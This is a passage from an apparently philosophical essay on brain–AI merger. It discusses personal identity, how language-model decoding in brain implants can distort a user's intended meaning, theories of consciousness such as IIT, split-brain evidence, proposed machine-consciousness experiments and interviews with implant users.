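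Turner and Schneider come close to this conclusion themselves. They recommend using AI components to supplement intact brain tissue rather than destroying the tissue and moving its work to a device or the cloud. But they warn that a person might not survive even additions if they were radical enough. In *The Future of the Mind*, Schneider imagines a woman who adds a chip for working memory, years later another that connects her to the internet, and then more enhancements. Schneider asks at what point the woman would no longer be the same person.

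Additions alone would not bring this about. Learning a million building regulations, like learning Spanish, would not remove any of Marta's childhood memories. Additions threaten her identity only if they alter or crowd out what was already there, for instance if new abilities change what she cares about. So for an added device, Schneider's argument about identity becomes a warning that the person may gradually change. How much people would change is an empirical question that her thought experiments can't answer.

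The difference between adding to a brain and replacing it may also blur. A surgeon could leave all of Marta's neurons in place while the AI took over so much of her remembering and planning that her brain had little left to do. Anyone who follows Turner and Schneider's advice should therefore ask both how much of the brain is left and what it still does. People may also feel pressure to replace more of the brain. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, thinks that matching the speed and capacity of nonbiological systems will probably require people to give up their biological core entirely.

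### One merger under three theories of the person

Philosophers disagree about what it takes for someone to go on existing. On psychological continuity theories, Marta survives as long as an unbroken chain of psychological links connects her to the later person. Some versions add that her brain must sustain the chain. On brain-based theories, her brain has to survive. In the version that Sauchelli takes from the philosopher Derek Parfit, enough of the same functioning brain must continue to exist without being divided between two bodies. On no-self theories, experiences occur, but no self has them.

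Suppose Marta's merger goes through five stages:

1. She gets an implant that only reads her brain, and uses it to control her drawing software.
2. The implant begins to send information back, and the AI's answers come to her as memories.
3. Ten years later, the AI suggests most of her decisions. She rarely remembers or plans anything without it, and her tastes have changed.
4. Surgeons replace half of her brain with circuits, one hundredth of the brain at a time.
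5. They replace the rest in the same way.

The verdicts below assume that the circuits support experience and preserve her psychology. If they don't, the last two stages would be disastrous under any of these theories.

| Stage | Psychological continuity | Brain-based | No-self |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Reading only | She survives | She survives | There is no self to lose, and little changes |
| 2. Answers as memories | She survives, with some memories that did not come from her own past | She survives | Some thoughts now begin in the AI |
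| 3. Reliance and drift | She survives if the chain is unbroken, but fewer direct links remain | She survives, however much her character has changed | Later thoughts have less in common with earlier ones |
| 4. Half replaced | She survives | Unclear: is half a brain enough, and do the circuits count as brain? | Experiences continue, and survival is not a further question |
| 5. All replaced | She survives, unless the theory requires a biological brain | She has died, unless the circuits count as her brain | The same as at stage 4 |

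None of the theories implies that Marta has died by stage 3. Neuralink, Merge Labs and Subsense all want to add something to the brain, so the dispute about replacing it doesn't yet apply to their plans. On the brain-based view, Marta is certainly alive at stage 3, but she may have become someone she would have disliked ten years earlier.

Some psychological theorists, including Marya Schechtman and Anthony Rudd, also require a person to have a story that makes sense of her life as a whole. Turner and Schneider discuss lifelogs, which turn pictures taken throughout the day by a wearable camera into a story of the wearer's life. A story put together by a device is closer to a biography than an autobiography. An AI that chose which of Marta's memories to bring back would have even more influence over her story. Turner and Schneider leave open whether this would weaken her identity, because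 having a story might be enough, even if she didn't compose it herself.

A merger could still do harm even if no-self theories are right, because pain is just as bad if there is no self behind it. Coseru also points out that one Buddhist school, the Personalists, held that persons are real, though neither identical to their bodies and mental processes nor different from them. They argued that if there were no self at all, there could be no killing.

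Coseru prefers to think of living things as processes, which makes change a normal part of being a person. But he doubts that artificial systems could reproduce biological intelligence, because organisms build and regulate themselves while machines depend on factories and power grids. That dependence is a weak reason to deny that a circuit could belong to a person, since a pacemaker also comes from a factory. It does show how much Marta would depend on other people to keep her mind working.

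### Parfit's reply, and whether gradual change helps

Parfit, in *The Unimportance of Identity*, argues that people worry too much about whether a future person would be them. He imagines a range of operations in which surgeons replace more and more of his cells with exact duplicates. If they replace none, he survives. If they replace all of them at once, many people would say only a replica is left. It is hard to believe that a few extra cells somewhere in between make the difference between life and death. No experiment could find such a point, because the person who woke up would always be inclined to believe he was Parfit.

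Parfit concludes that in the middle cases there is no hidden fact about whether he survives. Once we know which cells the surgeons replaced and how the later person's mind relates to his, we know everything that happened. We then only have to decide what to call the result, just as we would decide whether to call an audio system the same one after replacing half its components.

He then gives an argument about what matters:

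1. Personal identity just consists in other facts, about physical and psychological continuity.
2. If one fact just consists in others, only those other facts can matter.
3. So identity does not matter, and what matters must be one or more of the facts it consists in.

Mark Johnston rejects the second premise. He thinks the facts about continuity could matter because they add up to a person's survival, even if they would not matter by themselves. Parfit replies that this makes language more important than reality.

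Parfit's example of division supports his conclusion without relying on that premise. Suppose surgeons transplant the two halves of his brain into two bodies, and two people wake up with his memories and character. They can't both be Parfit, since they are two people, and nothing could make one of them Parfit rather than the other. Yet if only one half had survived, the person who received it would have been Parfit. The success of the other transplant doesn't worsen his relation to that person, so he seems to have lost his identity without losing anything worth caring about.

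This gives Marta a reason to worry less about the exact point at which a brain-based theorist would declare her dead, but not about becoming a zombie. Parfit himself insists that whether a creature is in pain or feels nothing is a real question, not just one about words.

His view also makes stage 3 look worse. He thinks most of what matters is psychological continuity and connectedness, which are partly matters of degree. Marta would keep her psychology if her cells were replaced with exact duplicates, but ten years of influence from an AI might change it a great deal. By stage 3 she could have lost much of what matters, even though she still had every neuron she started with.

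Parfit's view is awkward for people who want to merge in order to live longer. Transhumanists want to use technology to go beyond human limits, and *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism* lists longevity as one of their two reasons for replacing the nervous system with artificial parts. Anyone who relies on Parfit to show that replacement is harmless must also accept that being the same person has no special importance. It is then less clear why she should care so much about being the person who lives for centuries.

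A thought experiment of Parfit's casts doubt on the common view that a gradual merger would be safer than a sudden one. Chalmers, according to Zimmer's *Brain Cuttings* (2011), recommended uploading "neuron by neuron, staying conscious throughout". Parfit compares two ways of replacing a diseased brain. In one, surgeons perform a hundred operations, each replacing a hundredth of the brain with a replica of that part. In the other, they remove the whole brain before inserting any of the replicas. On the brain-based theory he is considering, the patient survives the first procedure, much as a ship survives when sailors replace its planks one at a time, but dies in the second. Parfit doubts that the order of removing and inserting parts could determine whether the patient survives, since both patients end up with the same new cells in the same arrangement.

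If he is right, gradual replacement is no better than sudden replacement at keeping a person alive. It may still preserve more of her psychology, as John Danaher argues in a passage that Agar quotes in *Letter from Agar to Danaher on latest IEET articles*. Agar worries that much of what people value depends on having human-level abilities. People care about Jane Austen's novels, for example, because they learn about human beings from them. Even if Marta changes very slowly, she may end up indifferent to Austen or to her own friends.

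A slow merger gives a person time to stop, but to use that time well, she would have to compare herself with her baseline from before the merger. If she only compares herself with who she was last month, gradual change could make the drift harder to notice.

### When a language model completes a thought

The AI could misinterpret what Marta is thinking even if her values stay the same. *Large Language Models as a Semantic Interface and Ethical Mediator* (Shenderuk-Zhidkov and Hramov, 2026) uses the phrase "agency erosion in translation" for the way a person's intention can change as it passes through a BCI and a language model.

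Suppose Marta looks at a drawing of a staircase and feels vaguely dissatisfied. The BCI reduces this complicated state to a simple signal, such as "negative reaction". A language model then uses context to interpret the signal. Because her client complained about costs this morning, it guesses that she thinks the staircase is too expensive, and it writes a fluent sentence saying so. She may actually have been bothered by how unwelcoming the staircase looked, which she had not yet put into words.

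A standard way to combine brain signals with a language model shows how this can happen:

P(sentence | signal) ∝ P(signal | sentence) × P(sentence)

The first term on the right is how well the sentence explains the brain signal, and the second is the probability the language model gives the sentence in that context. Suppose Marta's brain signal fits "unwelcoming" four times as well as "too expensive", but the language model gives "too expensive" twenty times the probability. The system then favours "too expensive" by five to one, even though "unwelcoming" fits the signal better. These numbers are invented, but *From Neurons to Conversation*, a review of speech BCIs (Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues, 2026), warns that when a decoder aims at higher-level language, the language model's predictions may dominate the neural evidence. Marta's most original thoughts would be most at risk,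 because a language model would give them the lowest probability.

People who use AI to write or speak already face a mild form of this problem. *Who Owns the Text?* (2026) describes how AI help makes writing easier but can weaken the writer's sense of authorship. *I, Robot?* (2025), a first-person account of an AI communication aid, cites users of another system who felt uncomfortable when its output blurred with their own voice. Their discomfort is partly a good sign, because it means they can still notice the difference. If the implant put "too expensive" into Marta's mind, she might conclude that this was what had been bothering her.

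Shenderuk-Zhidkov and Hramov also worry about deliberate influence. A BCI could track a person's attention and emotional reactions while an AI adjusted an advertisement or a political message until her brain responded as the sender wanted. They call this "digital neuro-hypnosis". Their paper is a conceptual analysis, and nobody has demonstrated as much control as the term implies. But an implant that only reads brain activity would be enough for this kind of influence, because the message could reach the person through an ordinary screen.

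### Education, drugs and other people

The obvious objection is that outside influences have always shaped people's minds. Turner and Schneider themselves list education and drugs among the ways to enhance the mind. Marta got much of her taste in staircases from teachers and colleagues, and has long forgotten which opinion came from whom. If those opinions are still her own, a thought cannot be inauthentic merely because it came from outside the person.

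The objection is right about where thoughts come from, but it also matters how they reach a person. When a teacher tells Marta that a staircase is ugly, she can disagree or ask why. A stimulant can affect her judgement without giving her that chance, but it can't give her a specific opinion, such as which supplier to use. An implant that supplies memories could give her a specific opinion without her usual chance to question it, which few ordinary influences do.

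An AI connected to Marta's brain could also adapt to reactions that she never shows. It could measure her response to each word and try a slightly different one, while a manipulative friend can watch her face but cannot measure her responses this way. A company could also change the opinions that these AIs express to thousands of people overnight with a software update, which it could not do with those people's friends.

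Turner and Schneider suggest that depending on a device may not reduce a person's autonomy if the device is part of her own cognitive system, because she is then relying on herself. This argument works well for Otto's notebook as long as nobody else writes in it, but badly for an AI that a company controls. If the AI is part of Marta's mind, the company changes part of her mind whenever it updates the model.

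Judging when a value has stopped being Marta's own is harder. A good test is whether, before the link, she would have accepted how the value came about if she had understood it. This is better than asking her afterwards whether she approves of the value, because the AI may also have changed the standards by which she judges. She might well have agreed to work with an AI that showed her hundreds of staircases and argued with her about them, but she would probably have refused one that secretly rewarded her brain whenever she looked at a particular supplier's products. The test is less useful for children, who have few settled values from which to judge their education, but anyone old enough to consent to an implant has enough settled values to apply it.

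By this test, an AI does not threaten authenticity just by being an AI. Shenderuk-Zhidkov and Hramov want users to be able to distinguish their own input from the model's suggestions, reject or edit what it produces, and communicate without it. With those abilities, Marta could treat the implant much like a well-read colleague whose advice she often takes but can always question.

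## What theories of consciousness predict, and how the predictions could be tested

Marta could question everything the AI gave her and still not know whether her experience had spread into it. The answer depends on whether the experience belongs to her brain alone or to her brain and the AI together, and theories of consciousness differ on this. Integrated information theory (IIT) gives the most exact answer. It implies that a close enough merger would end Marta's separate experience and create a new conscious subject, but that an AI running on ordinary computers could not take part in such a merger.

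### How integrated information theory finds a conscious system

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed IIT in 2004. He starts from experience instead of the brain. In *Integrated Information Theory* (2025), Tononi and Boly list five features they think every possible experience has. An experience exists for the person who has it. It is this experience and not another. It is unified, so someone looking round her bedroom doesn't see the left half and the right half separately. It is definite, in that it includes certain things and nothing more. It also has structure, as when someone sees a hand lying on a book. They then look for a physical system with the same five features, and conclude that it must have causes and effects within itself, and that these must belong to the system as a whole.

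IIT turns unity into a number. Take a group of neurons in its current state, and work out how far that state fixes what the group could have been doing just before and what it will do next. Then imagine cutting connections so that the group falls into separate parts, and work it out again. Some cuts make a large difference and others hardly any. Only the cut that makes the least difference counts, because a system is no more unified than its weakest link. In outline,

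φ(S) = the smallest loss of cause-effect power from any way of cutting S

where S is the group of neurons. If S consists of two halves that never interact, φ is zero, because separating them loses nothing. It is also zero if signals only ever travel forwards, since the later stages never affect the earlier ones.

Any neuron belongs to many overlapping groups, such as a patch of cortex, the whole cortex, and the cortex plus the cerebellum. Many of these groups have some integration. According to the exclusion postulate, only the group with the highest φ is conscious, and no group that overlaps with it can be. Tononi and Boly call this group the main complex. They measure the amount of consciousness in it, Φ, by adding up the φ values of all the cause-effect links that its parts specify and all the overlaps between those links. The possible number of links and overlaps grows rapidly with the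 number of units. Three on-off units can have at most 7 links and 127 overlaps, while four can have up to 15 links and 32,767 overlaps.

Nobody can calculate Φ for a brain, because that would require recording every neuron and then trying every possible cut, as the neuroscientist Jordan O'Byrne explains in Chipkin's *Expanding the Mind (Literally)* (2022). But researchers can test rougher consequences of the theory. Tononi and Boly expect the main complex to lie mostly in the central and rear parts of the cortex, where neurons form dense grids. The cerebellum has four times as many neurons, but they work in largely separate modules, and widespread damage there doesn't affect consciousness directly. In practice, researchers send a magnetic pulse into the brain and measure how complex the response is. The response is more complex when people are awake or dreaming than in dreamless sleep. This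 is good evidence that consciousness needs brain areas that interact in varied ways, but it doesn't specifically support exclusion.

### Where the border would fall in a merger

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Marta's brain has a Φ of 10. Engineers link it to an AI, and the joint system has a Φ of 8. Her brain has the higher value, so it is conscious by itself, and the AI only influences what she experiences. The engineers then add more channels until the joint system reaches 12. The joint system is now the only conscious subject, and Marta's brain, though still working inside it, no longer has an experience of its own. The example uses Φ both to find the border of the conscious system and to measure its consciousness, as older versions of IIT did.

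The change would be sudden. At a joint value of 9.9 the subject is Marta's brain, and at 10.1 it is the whole. If the engineers weakened the link and the joint value fell back to 8, the subject would just as suddenly be her brain again.

If IIT is right, years of co-adaptation could alter what Marta experiences long after disconnection, because the theory implies that the connections between neurons affect experience even when the neurons' activity stays the same. Tononi and Boly cite an experiment in which researchers repeatedly flashed two nearby spots together to strengthen the connections between the neurons responding to them. Afterwards, people saw the distance between two other spots as shorter than before. The neural activity triggered by those other spots was "presumably unchanged", so the result is only suggestive.

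Christof Koch, a neuroscientist who has developed IIT with Tononi, makes a similar prediction for two people. In a 2025 debate with the neurosurgeon Michael Egnor, transcribed in Mind Matters' *Neuroscientist Christof Koch proposes a bold brain experiment*, he imagines running 200 million fibres between their brains. At first he would still be Koch but would see what Egnor saw, as if wearing augmented-reality glasses. Once the number of fibres passed a threshold, both men's minds would vanish and one mind with four hemispheres would replace them. Koch calls this an "über-mind" in a passage from his book *The Feeling of Life Itself*, quoted by GeekWire. In an interview, organism.earth's *DMT and Integrated Information Theory*, he says that for such a mind to form, the Φ of the joined brains has to exceed the Φ of each brain by itself.

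Koch expects much less from a link to a computer. He told GeekWire it would be like having a search engine in one's head. IIT gives two reasons to agree with him.

First, the link between brain and computer is narrow. About 200 million fibres connect the two halves of a human brain, roughly 200,000 times the number of electrodes (1,024) in Neuralink's read-only implant. Even a two-way implant might not make the computer part of the conscious system, which Tononi and Boly call the main complex. They think that loops in which signals leave the main complex, pass through the cerebellum or basal ganglia, and come back strongly affect experience without becoming part of that system. A search that begins in Marta's cortex, runs in a data centre and returns as a memory looks very much like one of those loops.

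The other reason is the hardware. A conventional computer has a von Neumann architecture, in which a processor fetches instructions from memory and carries them out in sequence. In *Consciousness*, Tononi and Koch (2014) conclude that such a computer would experience next to nothing even while running a faithful simulation of a human brain. Tononi and Boly cite a later proof that a simple computer simulating an even simpler network of logic gates breaks up into many small modules, each with a trivially small Φ. These modules stay largely the same whatever the computer simulates, and the result holds for computers of any size.

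*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) explains that, under IIT, consciousness depends on how a system's physical parts affect one another, not on what its program does. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) illustrates this with small networks that behave the same way and pass through equivalent sequences of states. Two of them have equally integrated complexes, but one has a much lower Φ because its parts are related differently.

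If IIT is right about hardware, adding more channels to the link would not extend Marta's experience into a data centre, because the connections inside the computers would still be weak. By the same reasoning, replacing Marta's visual cortex with an ordinary digital chip would leave the gap in her experience that Schneider warns about.

She might not notice the loss. Turner and Schneider hope that patients would report it, but Tononi and Boly describe people with extensive damage to the visual cortex for whom half of visual space "ceases to exist". These people are typically unaware that anything is wrong.

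According to IIT, consciousness doesn't require living tissue. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) argues that it depends on causal organisation, and Koch thinks it would be an open question whether neuromorphic chips, which copy the way neurons connect, could be conscious. If IIT is right, a designer could keep Marta's experience inside her own brain by running the AI on ordinary servers.

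Critics find what IIT implies about hardware hard to accept. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) argues against it with versions of the gradual replacement thought experiment. Suppose surgeons replace Marta's neurons one at a time with digital parts that send exactly the same signals. She still says that the stairwell looks vivid, because the same signals reach her mouth. According to IIT, her experience fades to almost nothing and she never says so. This is less absurd than it sounds, because the patients who are missing half of space don't notice it either. But their damage also affects what they can do, while Marta's behavior wouldn't change.

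### Does a larger mind have to end the smaller one?

Koch's prediction that two people would vanish depends on the exclusion postulate. Without it, the joined brains could be conscious as a whole while each person's brain also remained conscious. Blackmon (2021), in *Integrated Information Theory, Intrinsicality, and Overlapping Conscious Systems*, argues for dropping the postulate from IIT.

He objects that exclusion makes consciousness depend on a comparison. He likens having the highest Φ to being the most attractive person at a party, since a person can lose that distinction without changing when somebody else arrives. He imagines neuroscientists embedding someone's brain in a larger system with a higher Φ. Exclusion implies that the brain would then stop being conscious, even if every neuron kept doing exactly what it would have done anyway.

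The problem is clearer if Marta has a physical twin. Marta's brain is part of a joint system with a Φ of 12. Her twin's brain receives the same signals at the same moments, but from a simple device that plays a fixed recording. Nothing that includes the twin's brain has a higher Φ than the brain itself, so the twin is conscious. Marta's brain is not conscious by itself, although the two brains are physically identical. Blackmon also points out that, oddly, if the twin knows she is conscious, she can work out without looking that she is not part of any larger system with a higher Φ.

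Tononi defends exclusion by arguing that it is simpler to suppose a brain contains one conscious system than many overlapping ones that make no further difference. Blackmon replies that this saves less than it seems to, because although there are fewer conscious things, every kind of physical system now comes in a conscious version and an unconscious one. The philosopher Hedda Hassel Mørch suggests a different solution, denying that consciousness consists of more basic properties. That doesn't help with the twins, because one is still conscious and the other is not.

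Blackmon's objection succeeds, at least against anyone who thinks that whether a brain is conscious should depend only on that brain. A supporter of IIT can accept the result about the twins, but that result fits badly with a theory that starts from the idea that experience exists for itself. If overlapping systems can be conscious, as Blackmon proposes, then an ordinary brain already contains many conscious subjects, which he admits is strange.

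If exclusion holds, a joint Φ of 12 means that Marta's brain no longer has its own experience. Without exclusion, her experience continues and a second, larger subject exists alongside it. The disappearance of the person is not an established consequence of a deep merger, because it depends on the most doubtful part of one disputed theory.

### Workspaces, bodies and binding

Global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars introduced and the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene developed, holds that information is conscious when one system broadcasts it across the brain, so that speech, memory and planning can all use it. Many specialised processes work at the same time without producing any experience, and they compete for access to this system. Someone may not be aware of a refrigerator's hum, for example, until it stops and the brain broadcasts the silence.

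In Marta's case, the question is whether the AI supplies content to the broadcast or helps carry it out. When it finds the stair width and stimulates her brain, it supplies content, and the width becomes conscious because her own brain then broadcasts it. But if the AI received each of her thoughts as it occurred and sent it back to the rest of her brain, and the thought lasted only as long as this exchange continued, the broadcast would run through both her brain and the AI.

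Engineers could test for the difference by disconnecting the AI while Marta was thinking about the stair width. If she could still say the number, remember it and use it in her drawing, the AI had only supplied it. If she lost the thought, the AI may have been part of the broadcast, or it may only have supported the broadcast, as her blood supply does. The test would therefore be better at ruling out the AI as part of the broadcast than at confirming that it was.

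Under global workspace theory, an ordinary computer could be conscious, because what matters is how a system uses information. The theory also does not imply that one subject must replace another in a merger, since two people with linked brains could share some broadcasts and keep others separate. Tononi and Boly disagree with the theory even about ordinary brains. They predict that activity in early sensory areas is enough for a simple visual experience, without any broadcast. Researchers can test that disagreement without merging a brain with an AI.

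Biological views hold that consciousness depends on life. Anil Seth, a neuroscientist, argues that the brain's basic task is to keep the body alive by predicting and controlling things like heartbeat and blood chemistry, and that experience arises from this. He thinks a machine that only computes is unlikely to be conscious. On this view, Marta's experience would stay in her living body, though an implant might change it profoundly by altering the signals her organs send to her brain. Device makers might extend her experience with living tissue if the tissue helped to regulate her body. Tononi and Boly point out that nobody has explained which feature of life is essential or why it should produce experience.

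The philosopher David Pearce starts from the binding problem, which is how the brain's separate activities form a single experience. When Marta sees a red brick fall, different neurons respond to its colour, shape and movement, yet she experiences one falling red brick. Pearce argues that a digital computer cannot bind its separate operations in this way, however intelligent it becomes. He suspects that brains do it through quantum states that join neurons together. If he is right, an AI on a digital computer could send Marta information but could never be part of her experience. Many scientists doubt that quantum states could last long enough in a warm brain. Binding would still need explaining if he is wrong about quantum states, but that alone doesn't show that computers are incapable of it.

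| View | What sets the border | Marta's link to an AI on ordinary computers | What might extend her experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| IIT | The system with the highest integration | Her brain stays conscious by itself | A dense two-way link to brain-like hardware; past a threshold, only the whole is conscious |
| IIT without exclusion | Integration, with overlap allowed | Her brain stays conscious | The same link, which would add a larger subject without ending hers |
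| Global workspace | The processes that carry out the broadcast | Stays in her brain if the AI only supplies content | An AI that takes part in the broadcast, on any suitable hardware |
| Biological views | Living processes that regulate the body | Stays in her brain and body | Perhaps living tissue that joins in this regulation |
| Pearce | Physical binding, probably quantum | Stays in her brain | Not a digital computer; perhaps another brain |

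These views all agree on where the border lies if the AI only looks things up and delivers the answers. That conclusion is safer than any that depends on choosing the right theory. The views disagree about tighter links, for which the closest thing to evidence comes from people whose brains were surgically divided and from twins born with joined brains.

### Divided brains and joined brains

Surgeons sometimes treat severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the thick bundle of fibres between the two halves of the brain. The patients seem normal in everyday life, but Roger Sperry and Michael Gazzaniga discovered in the 1960s that careful tests reveal a division.

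*No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy* (Bekir, Hopf and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical case. Researchers show the word "hot" on the left, where only the right hemisphere receives it, and "dog" on the right. The patient says that he saw "dog", because the left hemisphere controls his speech. When they ask him to use his left hand, which the right hemisphere controls, to draw what he saw, he draws a fire, and he never reports the two words together as "hot dog".

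Koch, in *What Split-Brain Patients Reveal About Consciousness*, thinks that such patients have two conscious minds in one skull. He describes a doctor asking a patient how many seizures she had had since the operation. Her right hand held up two fingers, and her left hand reached over and pushed them down. *Phenomenal disunities in the split brain* argues, more cautiously, that some patients' experience is divided. A rival interpretation is that their perception is divided but their consciousness is not. *Modeling observers as physical systems representing the world from within* (2017) mentions that connections below the cortex may still join the hemispheres. The tests clearly show that some information fails to cross from one hemisphere to the other, but they don't establish how many conscious subjects there are.

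Bekir and colleagues tested four patients who had undergone surgery to cut the corpus callosum. The cut was complete in three of them, but the fourth, BT, still had about one centimetre at the back because his surgeon had stopped early to avoid complications. In one task, an experimenter touched a finger on one of the blindfolded patient's hands, and the patient had to indicate the same finger on the other hand. In others, patients named objects they were holding or counted fingers at the edge of their vision. The three patients with complete cuts showed the usual disconnection between the hemispheres. The researchers had expected BT to pass only the visual tasks, but he passed all the tasks.

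*New findings in split-brain science* (Fernandez, 2025) describes a related brain-imaging study, which found that activity in BT's two hemispheres was fully synchronised. The researchers think his brain rerouted its connections through the remaining strip in the six years after surgery. Michael Miller, who worked on both studies, suggested that a connection at the back might be enough for unified consciousness. His suggestion fits IIT's emphasis on the rear of the cortex. It also fits the findings from earlier patients in *Interhemispheric functional connectivity*, which reports disconnection after cuts that include the rear of the callosum, while the effects of cuts at the front show up only on specific tests.

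Tononi and Boly predict that if doctors could gradually reduce communication across the callosum, at some point a tiny further reduction would suddenly split one consciousness into two. BT's results are compatible with this, because he lost most of his callosum with no measured loss of unity. But they are just as compatible with the view that a small bundle of fibers can carry enough information for ordinary tasks once the brain has adapted. BT is also only one patient, and the tests measured his performance rather than his experience.

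BT's case also suggests that merging two systems might take far fewer fibres than Koch's 200 million. That inference is risky, because BT's hemispheres had developed together and worked as one brain for 22 years before the operation, while Marta's brain and an AI would have no such history.

The Canadian twins Krista and Tatiana Hogan are the opposite case. They were born joined at the head, with a bridge of tissue between their thalami, the structures deep in the brain that relay signals to the cortex. Egnor says they see partly through each other's eyes, feel touch on each other's skin and share some emotions, yet have different personalities and sometimes fight. Such accounts come largely from the family and from documentaries. Koch said in the 2025 debate that scientists had not studied the twins because their parents keep researchers away. The reports are a reason to take shared sensation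 seriously but deserve much less weight than BT's tests.

Egnor thinks the twins' separate personalities show that the intellect is not physical. Koch's simpler explanation is that the bridge joins their thalami while each twin keeps her own pair of cortical hemispheres. IIT would then predict two subjects, which is what people who know the twins describe.

*Group Minds*, a philosopher's account of his research, argues that when both twins feel a pain, there is probably only one pain, which belongs to both of them. If that is true, exclusion is false, because two conscious subjects would overlap. Supporters of IIT could answer that the bridge carries the same signal to both brains and causes two similar pains. Both explanations predict that each twin will say "ouch", so asking the twins what they feel can't show which explanation is right.

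### Two experiments that would join a brain to a machine

Masataka Watanabe, a neuroscientist at the University of Tokyo, wants to find out whether a machine is conscious by connecting it to a person's brain. Qualia Computing's *A workable solution to the problem of other minds* (2015) proposes a similar method for testing other minds and uses the corpus callosum as its model for the connection. Watanabe has worked out a detailed design:

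1. Build a simulated network of spiking neurons, copying its initial connections from microscope images of a dead person's brain, and train it to see.
2. Cut the corpus callosum and the two smaller bundles between the hemispheres, and insert a thin chip with electrodes on both sides. A coating of living tissue encourages the cut fibres to grow onto the chip.
3. Connect one of the person's hemispheres to the machine, which takes the place of the other hemisphere.
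4. Show an image only to the machine's half of the visual field, and ask whether the person sees it.

According to the website of Watanabe's laboratory at the University of Tokyo, if we experience the machine's visual field, then visual consciousness must have arisen in the machine. Watanabe thinks conventional electrodes in the grey matter could not write information precisely enough, so he wants to use the fibres between the hemispheres. His ultimate aim is to move a person's memories into the machine so that she carries on there after her brain dies. One question raised on the Practical Ethics blog is how many conscious beings this procedure would produce.

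Research Features' *Rethinking our consciousness* reported in 2022 that the work was still theoretical. Watanabe thought then that the hardware might be ready in about a decade and that tuning the network would be harder. He was still arguing for the test in *Creating Conscious Machines* (Watanabe, 2024). The test would be very difficult to justify on a healthy volunteer, because a surgeon would have to cut the main connections between the halves of the volunteer's brain.

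Karim Jerbi and Jordan O'Byrne, at the University of Montreal, have designed an experiment that needs no surgery. As they described it to Chipkin in 2022, a participant looks at ambiguous images, such as fractals, while a magnetoencephalography (MEG) scanner records her brain activity. An algorithm guesses what she is beginning to see. If she starts to see a face, the computer changes the picture to look more like a face, her brain responds to the change, and the cycle continues. Jerbi and O'Byrne expect that a fast and rich enough loop will become, as far as consciousness is concerned, like another part of the brain.

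Participants describe their experience and fill in a questionnaire developed for psychedelic drugs. They then watch a recording of the images they produced and rate how similar it looks to what they saw in the loop. If the live loop has extended their consciousness, the recording should look noticeably different. Jerbi says a change in experience would support IIT without proving it. If nothing changed, either the theory would be in doubt or the loop would have been too limited.

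The experiment is a good way to study how feedback affects perception, but a doubtful test of IIT. The images reach the brain through the eyes, and Tononi and Boly say that the main complex excludes sensory pathways, as well as long loops that leave it and return. They also deny that ordinary computers can form a large complex. On their version of IIT, the computer in Montreal would not become part of anyone's consciousness, however strange the experience felt. The result, whether positive or negative, would therefore be weak evidence about their version.

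### Why a report of a wider mind would not be enough

Both experiments rely on what a person says about her experience, and a link that writes to the brain can change what she says. Suppose Watanabe's volunteer sees an apple in the machine's half of her visual field. Her report would be the same whether the machine had a visual experience that was part of hers, or processed the image without any experience and sent signals across the chip that made her remaining hemisphere produce the whole experience.

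Watanabe answers, in the abstract for his 2014 talk *Turing Test for Machine Consciousness and the Chaotic Spatiotemporal Fluctuation Hypothesis*, that copying the natural connections between hemispheres makes the result authentic, unlike the signals from present-day neural devices. Natural wiring would make crude artefacts less likely. But if two machines sent exactly the same signals through the chip and only one was conscious, the person's biological hemisphere would respond identically to both, and so would the mouth it controls. Even perfect natural wiring wouldn't let her tell which machine she was connected to.

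This difficulty resembles a general objection to IIT called the "unfolding argument". Engineers can in principle replace a network that contains loops with a feed-forward network that gives the same outputs for the same inputs. The looped network may have a high Φ while its replacement has a Φ of zero. Since the two would answer every question identically, critics argue that no experiment could show that one is conscious and the other isn't. *Integrated Information Theory and Isomorphic Feed-Forward Philosophical Zombies* (2019) adds that once someone accepts Φ as the right measure, they must interpret every result according to the theory. In 2025 a large group of critics argued in *Nature Neuroscience* that IIT's core claims cannot be tested even in principle.

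Tononi and Boly reply that the unfolding argument assumes that behaviour defines consciousness, which IIT denies. This is only partly fair, because critics only need to point out that scientists learn about other people's experience from their behaviour, including speech.

*On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) gives a better reply. Scientists can test IIT in healthy adults, whose experiences are in little doubt, and then apply it to harder cases if it does well. The prediction about simple visual experiences can be tested this way, and it could turn out to be false. So the charge is too sweeping against the whole theory. It is much stronger against what IIT implies about Marta's merger, because success with ordinary brains would leave both exclusion and the theory's conclusion about computers largely untested.

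The sudden disappearance of a subject would be especially hard to detect. In the invented example, Marta's neurons behave almost the same as the joint Φ rises from 9.9 to 10.1, so she would go on saying "I'm Marta, and I feel fine" in the same voice, even though a different subject would now be speaking if the theory is right.

Real patients also show that reports can miss large changes. According to Koch, people with split brains have their usual sense of self and notice no shrinkage in their field of view, even though tests reveal a deep division. With an implant, a report could also describe a merger that hasn't happened. The implant could stimulate a feeling of vastness in Marta while all her experience stayed in her brain, and an AI that helped put her thoughts into words might describe that feeling as a merger.

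To rule out some of these mistakes, researchers could switch the link on and off without telling Marta and check whether her reports changed with the link or with her expectations. They could also record the signals the AI sends to her brain and play them back with the AI disconnected. If she again described a wider mind, the feeling would not depend on a live connection to the AI. If she felt it only during the live exchange, the AI might be part of her experience, or her brain might just be reacting to signals that responded to its activity.

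## What implant users report about agency and selfhood

Marta's own account could not show whether her experience had spread into the AI. It would be much better evidence about whether the implant felt like part of her or like an intruder, because that question is about how things seem to her. Nobody has an implant like hers, but researchers have interviewed people with simpler devices and run experiments on the sense of agency, the experience of being the one who causes an action or thought.

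### One device, two opposite reactions

In an Australian trial, surgeons gave 15 people with drug-resistant epilepsy an implant that predicted seizures. Electrodes on the surface of the brain recorded its activity, and software learned which patterns tended to come before each patient's seizures. A hand-held unit warned the patient with lights or sounds, so they could take medication or get somewhere safe. The implant did not stimulate the brain.

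Gilbert, Cook and colleagues (2017), in *Embodiment and Estrangement*, interviewed six of the 15, five in person for about an hour each and one by email. They asked open questions about living with epilepsy, feeling in control and the sense of self, then grouped the answers by theme. Such interviews can reveal experiences that no questionnaire would have asked about, but six volunteers cannot show how common those experiences are.

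Four of the six patients said the device had given them more confidence or control. Patient 1 said he could "push on and do what I wanted to do", such as play cricket, and he didn't think the implant had changed him as a person. Patient 4 ignored the device's warnings and carried on as before.

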